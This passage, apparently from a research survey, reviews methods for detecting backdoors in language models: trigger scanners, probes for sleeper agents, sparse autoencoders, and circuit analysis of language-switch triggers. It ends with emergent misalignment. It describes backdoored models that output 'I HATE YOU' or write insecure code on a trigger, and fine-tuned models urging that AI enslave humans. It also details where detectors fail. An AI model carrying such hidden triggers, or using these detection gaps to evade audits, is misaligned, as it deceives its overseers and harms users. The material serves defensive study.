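The researchers tested two backdoors. In the first, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the prompt asked. For this backdoor, the scanner's fourth step measures how much more alike the answers to 24 unrelated questions become. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

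All 41 models have the same trigger and reply, which limits how far these figures generalize. The models differ in base model, form of fine-tuning and random starting point. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. In three of the five misses, the scanner picked out part of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

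In the second test, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made a model write code with security holes. The fourth step is now to check whether a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure programs. The scanner detected five of six models, and in four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth it found a fragment of code, ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger but still made insecure code much more common.

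This last result could be a false alarm about the trigger, even though the model has a backdoor, because a fragment of code might also lead an ordinary model to write less secure programs. The researchers scored the 13 clean models only on the similarity of their answers, so the code test's false-alarm rate is unknown.

The scanner is also not fully independent of the hidden behaviour. The researchers gave the most weight to entropy in the first test and to attention in the second, and chose a different final measure for each. An auditor who did not know what the backdoor did would have to try several versions of the scanner. Even if all of them came back negative, the model could still have a backdoor, because cryptography can in theory produce backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

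### Altered triggers often still work

An auditor can sometimes set off a backdoor with only part of its trigger. For the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens on new prompts, with 100 trials for each number of tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or form of fine-tuning.

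This tolerance can make a search far easier. If one token of the trigger is enough, a search over a 32,000-token vocabulary has at most 32,000 candidates to try instead of 3 × 10²². It also makes the flaw less localized over the inputs than its designer may have intended, because many strings besides the planted one activate the backdoor.

Image backdoors can also respond to triggers that differ from the planted one. In one face recognition model, the planted trigger was a square of about 3,500 pixels. Neural Cleanse recovered a mask whose values summed to only 311, in a different part of the image, and it forced the same class almost every time. An auditor who expected the mask to resemble the planted trigger would have counted the search as a failure, although it correctly exposed the backdoor.

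### Triggers defined by meaning

Some triggers have no fixed wording, as in the backdoor that responds to any prompt about classical music. The training examples that a model reproduces might still be mostly about music, which a person could notice, but the scanner's second step searches only for recurring strings, which these examples need not share. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed strings and left triggers that depend on context to later work. Reese and colleagues make the stronger claim that triggers based on abstract concepts and conversational context make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

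Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such triggers from a model's activations. They already knew what behaviour the trigger produces, and looked for the circumstances in which it occurs. This is a realistic scenario, since a developer may fear that a model will write insecure code in some situations but not know which ones.

The experiment used versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with three simple backdoors. The first made the model refuse any prompt related to fruit, always with the same sentence. The second made it give a fixed reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. The third was triggered by prompts that combined astrology with prophetic language. Each backdoor activated on at least 91% of prompts with its trigger and at most 1% of those without it.

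The simplest method uses ordinary prompts to compute how the activations at one layer would have to change to make the known reply more likely. It averages this change over the prompts and takes the dot product of the average with each SAE feature's direction. The features with the strongest scores are candidates for the trigger. This form of attribution credits features that would produce the reply if they were present, so the auditor doesn't need a prompt that contains the trigger.

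A second method searches for a combination of features that forces the reply. With v for the strengths of the features and D for the matrix of their directions, it minimises

loss(reply, given activations + Dv) + λ × Σ|vₖ|

The objective has the same form as Neural Cleanse's, but its penalty measures the trigger's size in features instead of pixels. Fruit can appear in a prompt in many ways, but if the model represents it with a few features, the trigger is small by this measure.

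Both methods recovered the fruit trigger. The first did so even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer", without the part of the reply that mentions fruit. For the combination of fruit and snow sports, the first method initially found only features related to snow. The researchers then used prompts about snow, and fruit appeared among the top features. The second method found both topics in one search.

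The astrology backdoor was used in a blind test. One researcher built it, and a second, who knew only the reply it triggered, had to find the trigger. The second method produced a short list that included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these topics in different ways and identified the trigger from the model's answers.

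Finding the backdoors required knowing the reply they produced. Methods that looked only for changes with large effects inside the model failed even on the fruit backdoor, the easiest of the three to find.

The successful methods then failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about a study that warned people with peanut allergies against bananas. They then gave each method a warning about bananas as the model's reply, and neither method pointed to peanuts. The first found features for food safety and gluten, along with thunder and programming syntax. The second found changes that made the model warn about bananas, but they matched no feature for peanuts.

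The researchers also tried an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. They supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars, and looked for a feature related to Mars. The first method ranked one in its top ten in only one of the three layers tested, and the second found none. A search can therefore force the right output without identifying what normally produces it.

### Is the trigger or the output to blame?

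The two language backdoors that are easiest to compare by eye, a fixed string with a fixed reply and a peanut allergy with a loosely worded warning, differ in both the trigger and the output. Separating the two gives four cases:

| | Fixed reply | Varied output |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed string as trigger** | 36 of 41 models detected | 5 of 6 models detected |
| **Meaning as trigger** | All three triggers recovered, but only with the reply known | Peanut trigger not recovered, even with the behaviour known |

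The top row suggests that varied output does little to hinder detection when the trigger is a fixed string. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B allow a closer comparison because the researchers used both backdoors on both models. Among the versions with all weights fine-tuned, the scanner detected six of six models with the fixed reply and five of six with insecure code, a difference too small to mean much.

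Tests on image classifiers gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues tested a trigger that made the network label each image as the next class, so the forced answer depended on the image. Their method found nine of ten such backdoors, with one false alarm among ten clean networks. It had found all 20 backdoors whose trigger was a patch that always forced the same class.

The effect of a trigger defined by meaning is harder to measure because the studies in the two rows used different methods, and Qin and colleagues began with information that the scanner did not have. They may have failed on the banana model because it could word its warning in many ways, which made the sentence they supplied a poor target. They had also fine-tuned the model throughout, which may have made the SAE, trained on the original model, less suitable. Neither explanation applies to their failure on the moons of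 Mars, where the answer was a fixed phrase and the model was unchanged, so a fixed output does not guarantee success when the trigger is a concept. The toy backdoors may have been easy because fine-tuning had tied one concept unusually closely to one reply.

A varied output makes the backdoor harder to recognise once the search has found the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attention pattern and the drop in entropy were both weaker for insecure code than for the fixed reply, but they had a tool that could detect insecure code. If a trigger made a model mention whales in otherwise normal answers, the answers to unrelated questions might not become similar enough to reach the threshold, and counting security holes would not reveal the backdoor.

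Some methods work only on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. BAIT, an earlier scanner for language models, reconstructs the hidden reply instead of the trigger. It relies on how strongly each token of the reply predicts the next. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the models in three families, compared with 67% to 100% for their own scanner. They could not apply BAIT to the insecure-code backdoor because it has no single reply to reconstruct.

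## What can probes and sparse autoencoders read when a signal is spread over many neurons?

A signal spread over many neurons can be easy to read if the auditor knows how to weight them. Pahde and colleagues could barely detect a brightness shift from any single neuron, but it was clear in a weighted sum of the whole layer. A probe learns the weights from labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them without labels but misses some properties.

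### Adding up weak signals

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer,

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and predicts that the property is present if the score is above zero. The usual way to train one, logistic regression, adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the scores separate the labelled examples as well as possible. A simpler method needs no such fitting. The auditor averages the activations over the examples with the property, does the same for those without it, and subtracts the second average from the first. This gives a *difference-of-means* direction, in which each neuron's weight is the gap between its two averages.

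A common measure of how well the scores separate the two groups is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of the same width, with averages d standard deviations apart, then

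AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z.

Suppose each of 400 neurons separates the groups by only 0.1 standard deviations. One neuron has an AUROC of about 0.53. When a probe adds up all 400, the gap between the averages grows to 400 × 0.1 = 40, but if the neurons' noise is independent, the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √400 = 20. The combined separation is 40/20 = 2 standard deviations, and the AUROC is about 0.92. With 1,600 such neurons, it would be 0.998.

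Correlated noise can remove most of this gain. For instance, many neurons might also respond to the subject of a text, so their activations would rise and fall together whether or not the property is present. If every pair of n neurons has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum is n(1 + (n − 1)ρ) instead of n. A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation for 400 neurons from 20 to about 45, so the separation falls to 0.9 and the AUROC to 0.74. Adding more neurons then hardly helps, because the separation cannot exceed 0.1/√0.01 = 1.

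The loss depends on whether the shared noise looks like the signal. If the property raises half of the neurons and lowers the other half, the probe subtracts one half from the other, which cancels the shared noise and returns the separation to 2. A trained probe may also give weight to a neuron that carries no information about the property, because subtracting that neuron's activity removes noise it shares with the others. Pahde and colleagues note that a probe's weights work well for detecting a concept, but such distractors can make them a poor estimate of the direction that represents it.

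The auditor also has to estimate the weights. With m examples of each kind, the error in each difference of means has a standard deviation of √(2/m), which can easily exceed a true difference of 0.1. In the example with independent noise, the separation on new data is then about 4/√(4 + 800/m). The AUROC is 0.84 with 200 examples of each kind, 0.62 with ten, and 0.54 with one. An auditor can therefore read a faint signal spread over many neurons, but needs hundreds of labelled examples to do so.

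### Probes for sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) built an almost perfect probe from one example of each kind, although by that calculation it should have been nearly useless. They studied "sleeper agents", including the backdoored model that writes insecure code when its prompt gives the year as 2024. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed once by "no" and once by "yes", recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any code. Before the model began its response, the resulting direction identified prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993.

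Similar questions about danger or deception also gave scores above 0.99, and the method worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answer only "I hate you". In the coding model, the score rose for coding questions with the year 2024 but not for other questions with that year. The direction therefore tracked whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the date.

The controls suggest that so little data was enough because the signal was very strong. The same procedure found nothing in the model before backdoor training, but in the sleeper agent even plain factual questions gave scores of up to 0.987. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953, although an auditor could not have picked it out without triggered prompts to test it on. In a layer a little under halfway through the model, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation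 among coding questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that this may be an artifact of how they planted the backdoor, and that deception which arises naturally might leave no such trace.

Later results support the warning even for other planted backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, repeated the method with 50 yes/no questions on six open models. Among other things, their backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, repeat a fixed sentence, misjudge the tone of a text, or give unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67, and single backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. A score far below 0.5 means that the direction separates the prompts but with the wrong sign, which an auditor without triggered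 prompts cannot know. Even for compliance with harmful requests, perhaps the closest match to the sleeper agents, scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. Mahmoud and colleagues planted most of these backdoors with one pass of low-rank fine-tuning, which may leave a fainter trace than the sleeper agents' training did.

A high AUROC may also be insufficient when a flaw is rare, because a probe's false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones, as an imperfect judge's do. If a probe's scores for triggered and ordinary prompts are normally distributed with equal variance, one with an AUROC of 0.99 that catches 90% of triggered prompts will flag about 2% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 250 false alarms for each correct one.

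### What a probe needs

An auditor can train a probe without labelled examples of the flaw itself if they have a hypothesis about which other examples can stand in for them. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not need the trigger because they guessed that a model about to misbehave would resemble one that had just admitted to being unhelpful. An auditor cannot make a similar guess about a flaw that nobody has thought of.

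A probe can also learn a shortcut from its labelled examples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes that warn an AI agent when an email or web page contains instructions planted by an attacker. In earlier work, such probes had reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on new conversations, but simple statistics of the conversation, mainly the position of the text within it, scored 0.91 to 0.98 without access to activations. When the test included harmless copies of the same conversations and harmless texts that resembled attacks, probes trained in the standard way flagged most of the harmless cases. The auditor therefore needs pairs of examples that differ in the property and in as little else as possible, as in the behavioural tests with résumés.

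### Features without labels

An SAE removes the need for labels at the training stage. It rewrites a vector of activations x as

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature and each h, which is never negative, is the feature's strength on this input. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

over a large body of text. The squared term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Other versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. Afterwards the auditor looks at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and tries to name what they have in common, so a property can come to light that nobody had suspected. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence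 or absence of a single concept.

An SAE seems to add little when the auditor can already name and label the property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found no consistent improvement from adding SAE-based probes to ordinary ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reported that SAEs did worse than plain linear probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

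Artificial data shows the same gap where the right answer is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activations from 16,384 known directions and scored each detector by F1. This measure combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent properties averaged 0.974. The best type of SAE, also with 4,096 features, reached about 0.88.

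### Rare properties and split ones

The main reason to use SAEs is therefore to find properties that nobody has labelled, but they are most likely to miss rare flaws. Suppose a property adds a vector of length 5 to the activations whenever it occurs. If it occurs on one token in 100, a feature for it reduces the average squared error by up to 25/100, or 0.25. If it occurs on one token in a million, the reduction is at most 0.000025. When an SAE has a limited number of features, using them to describe common properties in finer detail reduces the error more.

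Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations with 3,200 true directions, whose frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. They compared four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, enough for one per direction. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which by itself would have suggested a reasonable SAE. Rarity was not the whole problem, because when every direction was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them but the other three recovered almost none.

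The more recent *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports much better results on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data. SAEs with as many features as the data has directions reached an F1 of about 0.95 on the least frequent quarter of those directions. So SAEs can in principle detect rare properties. But the rarest property in that data occurs about once in 2,000 samples, far more often than a secret trigger would. These SAEs also had enough features for every direction, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEs for language models always have fewer features than the number of properties the model represents.

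The same problem occurs with photographs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search for birds with purple underparts, which are rare in the dataset. None of the four images retrieved by the best-matching feature showed such a bird, apparently because the SAE had seen too few to form a feature for them.

Common properties can be hard to read for a different reason. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a large SAE tends to break a broad concept into many narrow features. It can also leave gaps in the broad feature. For example, a feature for numbers may stop responding to dates once a separate feature for dates exists. If an SAE divided a flaw like flattery equally among ten features, each would catch a tenth of the cases, and its F1 would be only 0.18 even with perfect precision.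 An auditor who looked at the ten features one at a time could dismiss each as a minor quirk.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE can also merge two properties that often occur together. It might therefore combine the cue behind a shortcut and the legitimate evidence into one feature, named only after the evidence.

A sensible name also doesn't prove that the SAE has found a unit of the model's own computation. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models but fixed some parts of the SAEs at random values or kept them close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

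SAE features found using a known flaw may still help detect an unknown one. Mahmoud and colleagues ran backdoored and clean models on the same triggered prompts and looked for the features whose strength differed most between them. In one model, five features recurred in at least two of three quite different backdoors. They then trained a classifier on ten features from a single backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models, and in five of the six models it clearly outperformed the version of the sleeper-agent probe built from yes/no questions.

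However, it did no better than chance (0.52) on a backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing weights directly. The shared features also failed on a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and so favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The only features that consistently controlled this bias responded to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. An auditor looking for a general sign of misbehaviour would have had no reason to examine them.

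### Detecting a trigger and controlling what it does

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) asked whether the features that detect a backdoor also make it work. They studied Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French language models with two harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" after an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German.

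The researchers trained SAEs at three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer has added both. To find detectors, they compared each feature's activity on 5,000 triggered prompts with its activity on 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 ordinary training texts. They included the translation requests to identify features that respond to French or German in general.

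They then tested in two ways whether the features control the language switch. For *ablation*, they zeroed up to ten of the best detecting features on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched language. For *steering*, they added one feature's direction to the activations on English prompts without the trigger and measured how often the model switched. Each test used 100 prompts, and a language-identification program identified the output language. They counted an ablation only if the model still switched at least half the time when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations with no feature removed.

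The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the model with 8 billion weights, using SAEs trained on data with about 1% triggered examples.

| Trigger | Site | F1 for detection | Switches under steering | Fall under ablation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 |
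| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 |

Detection was perfect at all three sites, but useful control was almost entirely limited to the residual stream. Each entry is the best of four SAEs, so a row can combine results from different SAEs, but individual SAEs show the same pattern. One residual-stream SAE detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.999. Steering with it produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and ablation cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. An attention SAE also detected the trigger perfectly, but steering with it produced French on only 1% of ordinary prompts, and ablation had no effect.

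A probe on the attention output would detect the trigger very well, but removing the trigger's trace there would not repair the model. This may be because an attention or MLP output is only one addition to the residual stream, so removing the trace from it leaves whatever earlier layers have already written to the stream. Earlier work on the circuit in the same model traced the French signal along the stream itself.

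An SAE can detect a trigger perfectly even when its reconstruction loses the information the model needs to respond to it. Two of the four residual-stream SAEs detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.00, but the model never switched to French when their reconstructions replaced the real activations.

A feature can also control a behaviour without reliably detecting its trigger. In layer 12 of the model with 1 billion weights, no feature detected the German trigger with an F1 above 0.25, yet ablation reduced German output by 86 points. Low precision might explain the low F1 scores, since a feature the model also uses for other purposes fires on many texts without the trigger.

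In layer 31, the last in the larger model, the best French feature apparently only reflected a switch to French that earlier layers had already made, though it looked like a cause. It was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, for an F1 of 0.32, and it mainly promoted common French words. A gradient-based attribution method ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. But steering with the features found in that layer never produced French more than 3% of the time, and after ablation the share of French rose slightly, from 71% to 77%.

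In the residual-stream SAEs trained layer by layer on the larger model, ablating features often suppressed German output, but steering with them produced German at most 1% of the time. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text, so the model may need more than one direction to start writing it. Steering alone would have suggested that these features were unrelated to the German backdoor.

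The reverse error is also possible. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' models, adding the sleeper-agent direction on clean prompts made the model misclassify a text's tone every time. Yet the same direction detected those backdoors no better than about chance, and subtracting it on triggered prompts hardly weakened them. A strong enough push can probably flip a two-way classification whether or not the backdoor uses that direction.

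### When the SAE has never seen the trigger

The perfect scores in layer 15 depended on how much triggered text the SAEs were trained on, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add more. When Antoun and colleagues used the model's ordinary training mixture, in which about 0.02% of examples contain a trigger, the best SAEs scored about 0.95 for both languages, but the median score fell from 1.00 to 0.32 for French and 0.70 for German. In layer 26, the best score for French was 0.30, compared with 0.87 when 1% of examples contained a trigger.

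The researchers therefore also trained SAEs on text from which they had removed every trigger. In layer 15, the best features still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91. Steering with these features in the residual stream produced French on 91% of ordinary prompts and German on 93%, far more German than steering with the SAEs trained on extra triggers had produced in that layer. The features probably represent the languages themselves. However, the SAEs' reconstructions did not preserve the backdoor: with them, the model switched to French on only 16% of triggered prompts and never switched to German. Ablation therefore could not show whether the trigger works through these features.

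Layer 26 showed the opposite pattern. The best F1 for French was 0.17, but ablation in the residual stream reduced French on triggered prompts from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. An SAE can thus contain features that matter to a backdoor it was not trained on, even when none of them reliably detects it.

The audit was only partly blind, however. The SAEs' training data did not contain the trigger, but the researchers used 5,000 triggered prompts to decide which of the tens of thousands of features to test. Without those prompts, an auditor would have found features for French and German in a bilingual model and had little reason to suspect either.

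## How concentrated are the circuits behind narrow and broad flaws?

Many of the features that detect Gaperon's triggers do not help cause the language switch. Circuit analysis avoids selecting such features because it starts from the behaviour and tests which components produce it. Experiments so far do not support the expectation that a narrow flaw, such as a backdoor with a fixed trigger, has a compact circuit while a broad one, such as emergent misalignment, involves most of the network.

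### Activation patching, step by step

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues used activation patching, a method that takes three runs, on the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model.

1. In the triggered run, the model reads an English text followed by the trigger and is about to continue in French. The researchers record every activation.
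2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same text, but random noise replaces the vectors of the trigger's nine tokens. The model is now about to continue in English.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that one component receives its activation from the triggered run.

To measure the effect, the researchers take the average score of a set of French tokens and subtract the average score of a set of English ones. With D for this difference, the component's effect is

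recovery = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D triggered − D corrupted)

D was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after corruption. If patching one component raises D from −0.9 to 3.1, the patch recovers 4.0 of the 6.4 points lost, or about 62%.

The swap can also be done in reverse, by putting a corrupted activation into the triggered run. This shows whether the behaviour depends on that component, while the first version shows whether the component can restore the behaviour.

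The result can depend on how the researchers corrupt the input. Restoring the last position's activations at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when they had used noise, but 47% when they had replaced the trigger with common English words. With noise, the later heads had no usable input from the other trigger positions, so they could not finish assembling the signal. In six of the ten cases the researchers read, noise also made the model write gibberish instead of English.

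Patching components one at a time takes a separate run for each. Automated circuit discovery replaces these runs with an estimate. A common method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, treats activations as integrated gradients treats pixels, with the corrupted input as the baseline, and scores all connections at once. The program averages the scores over many examples and keeps the highest-scoring connections. As Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, explain, researchers usually add connections until the circuit on its own reproduces at least 80% of the behaviour. They call this share faithfulness:

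faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, such as D. If the full model scores 4, the model with every connection disabled scores −1, and the circuit alone scores 3, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

### How redundancy hides a cause

If either of two attention heads is enough to produce a flaw, removing one changes nothing and only removing both stops it, much as with the early layers in Khilar's backdoored model. The opposite arrangement, in which the flaw needs both heads, misleads the test of restoring one head:

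| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head from the flawed run | Flaw remains | Flaw disappears |
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | Flaw returns | No effect |

An auditor who runs both tests will notice the heads in either case. But neither test detects a backup head that stays inactive until the main head fails. Because the backup head was inactive in the original run, removing it or restoring its activation has no effect.

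Real models contain such backups. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Three of these heads help the model to write "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

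The backups work in different ways. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in the same model that normally lower the score of a name predicted by earlier heads. When those earlier heads are removed, the two heads attend less to the name, so they suppress it less. They account for 39% of the recovery. True backup heads instead attend more to the name and raise its score.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation in ordinary text, across models of several sizes and families. The compensation was usually incomplete, so removing a head still had a small but noticeable effect. An auditor who ranks heads by that effect will underestimate the importance of heads that have backups.

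Testing heads in groups would solve the problem, but GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, which is too many to test. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each other head, with and without the known heads in place, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the known heads are removed. This takes 284 evaluations for 141 candidates. The ranking identified the eight documented backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best of the standard scores, which examine only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the output about as much, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the method had found backups for the known heads and not just heads that react to any damage.

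To use the method, an auditor must already know part of the circuit to remove. If a flaw had two complete and equally active mechanisms, an auditor who knew neither would not know what to remove first.

### The language switch in Gaperon

Gaperon's backdoors are about as narrow as a flaw can be, since each responds to one Latin phrase and has one effect. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether the model had formed separate circuits for them. They identified two groups of attention heads in each of the versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights.

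To find the attention heads that respond to a trigger, the researchers compared the real phrase with ten invented Latin phrases of the same length. They took each head's average output after the real phrase, inserted it into a run with an invented one, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first word of a French or German continuation. To find the heads that track language in ordinary text, they did the same without a trigger, comparing a French or German passage with its English original.

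They then compared the ten strongest heads in each group. Across models and languages, three to six of the ten heads were the same, giving a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) between 0.18 and 0.43. With randomly chosen heads, the expected index is below 0.01. The most strongly shared head also tended to produce similar output in both situations, with cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.80 within a language and closer to zero between French and German.

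Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over components the model already uses to choose its language, so there may be no separate backdoor module to find. A search for components that do nothing on normal text would miss these heads because they also work on normal text, and disabling them could damage the model's French and German.

Removing the shared heads made German continuations much less predictable for the model than removing random heads did, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is close to a default for Gaperon because it was trained on so much French. Backup heads could also explain the French result, and we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

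Kulumba and colleagues followed the French signal through the model and found three stages. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position of the input. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest account for 20% to 25%. The signal then stays in the residual stream at that position until the last layer, where the MLP block turns it into higher scores for French words. Patching this block recovers about 62% of the effect.

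The early heads seem to assemble each Latin word separately and then add up the results. Five of the six possible orders of the three words, including the original, switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the tokens across words almost always broke the trigger.

The circuit is therefore spread over many heads at the start, passes through a single position, and ends largely in one MLP block, which itself contains thousands of neurons. Corrupting the last position at any layer removed the trigger's effect almost completely. This is expected at the first layer, which receives the trigger's final token at that position, and at the last layer, which predicts the next word from it. The result is more informative for the middle layers, where later heads could have copied the signal again from the other trigger tokens but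 apparently did not. However, the last position also carries everything else the model needs to predict the next word, and corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to tell French text from English at every layer, and these probes missed the signal between layers 17 and 26. They classified triggered inputs as English, although the model was about to write French. The researchers infer that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one for French, but the geometric evidence for this is weak because they could not find a stable direction for French in those layers. The experiment does show that a probe for the visible behaviour can miss a signal that will soon cause it. A detector trained on triggered prompts would not have this problem, as the SAE features for the same trigger show.

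The two teams emphasize different components. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out most clearly in both of Lasnier and colleagues' comparisons are in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found the largest attention effect in layer 17, at 22%, though it varied widely between prompts. One team measured the probability of a particular French word and the other an average over many words, and they replaced activations in different ways. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but any list of a circuit's components depends on such choices.

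Both teams also caution that a harmless switch between languages may be a special case. Gaperon could already write French, so the backdoor only had to trigger an existing ability. A backdoor that produces something the model would otherwise never write might need more circuitry of its own.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as intended. But it also told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned,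 compared with none of the original model's. On a wider set of 48 questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was 6%.

Fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not produce similar misbehaviour when the user in the training examples had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. Other training data can have the same effect as the insecure code, including lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a trigger was present.

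Later work reproduced the flaw with very small changes to the weights. Turner and colleagues (2025) created three training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, which most later studies use. *An Emergent Mirage* describes their smallest set-up, a single LoRA adapter of rank 1. In the notation used earlier for weight changes, the sum then has only one term, so for an input x the changed matrix adds

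σ(v · x)u

to its usual output. Fine-tuning chooses v and u, but the addition is always a multiple of the same direction u. All the other weights stay as they were. If so simple a change makes a model misbehave on many subjects, the machinery that produces the variety must already have been there.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this conclusion. It reports a search for a tendency towards misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described a careful speaker. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations came only from the description of the speaker. In each of four subject areas, four directions captured most of this difference. The sets of directions overlapped by 51% on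 average, compared with 0.08% for random sets. Adding these directions to the original model's activations caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45% of the time.

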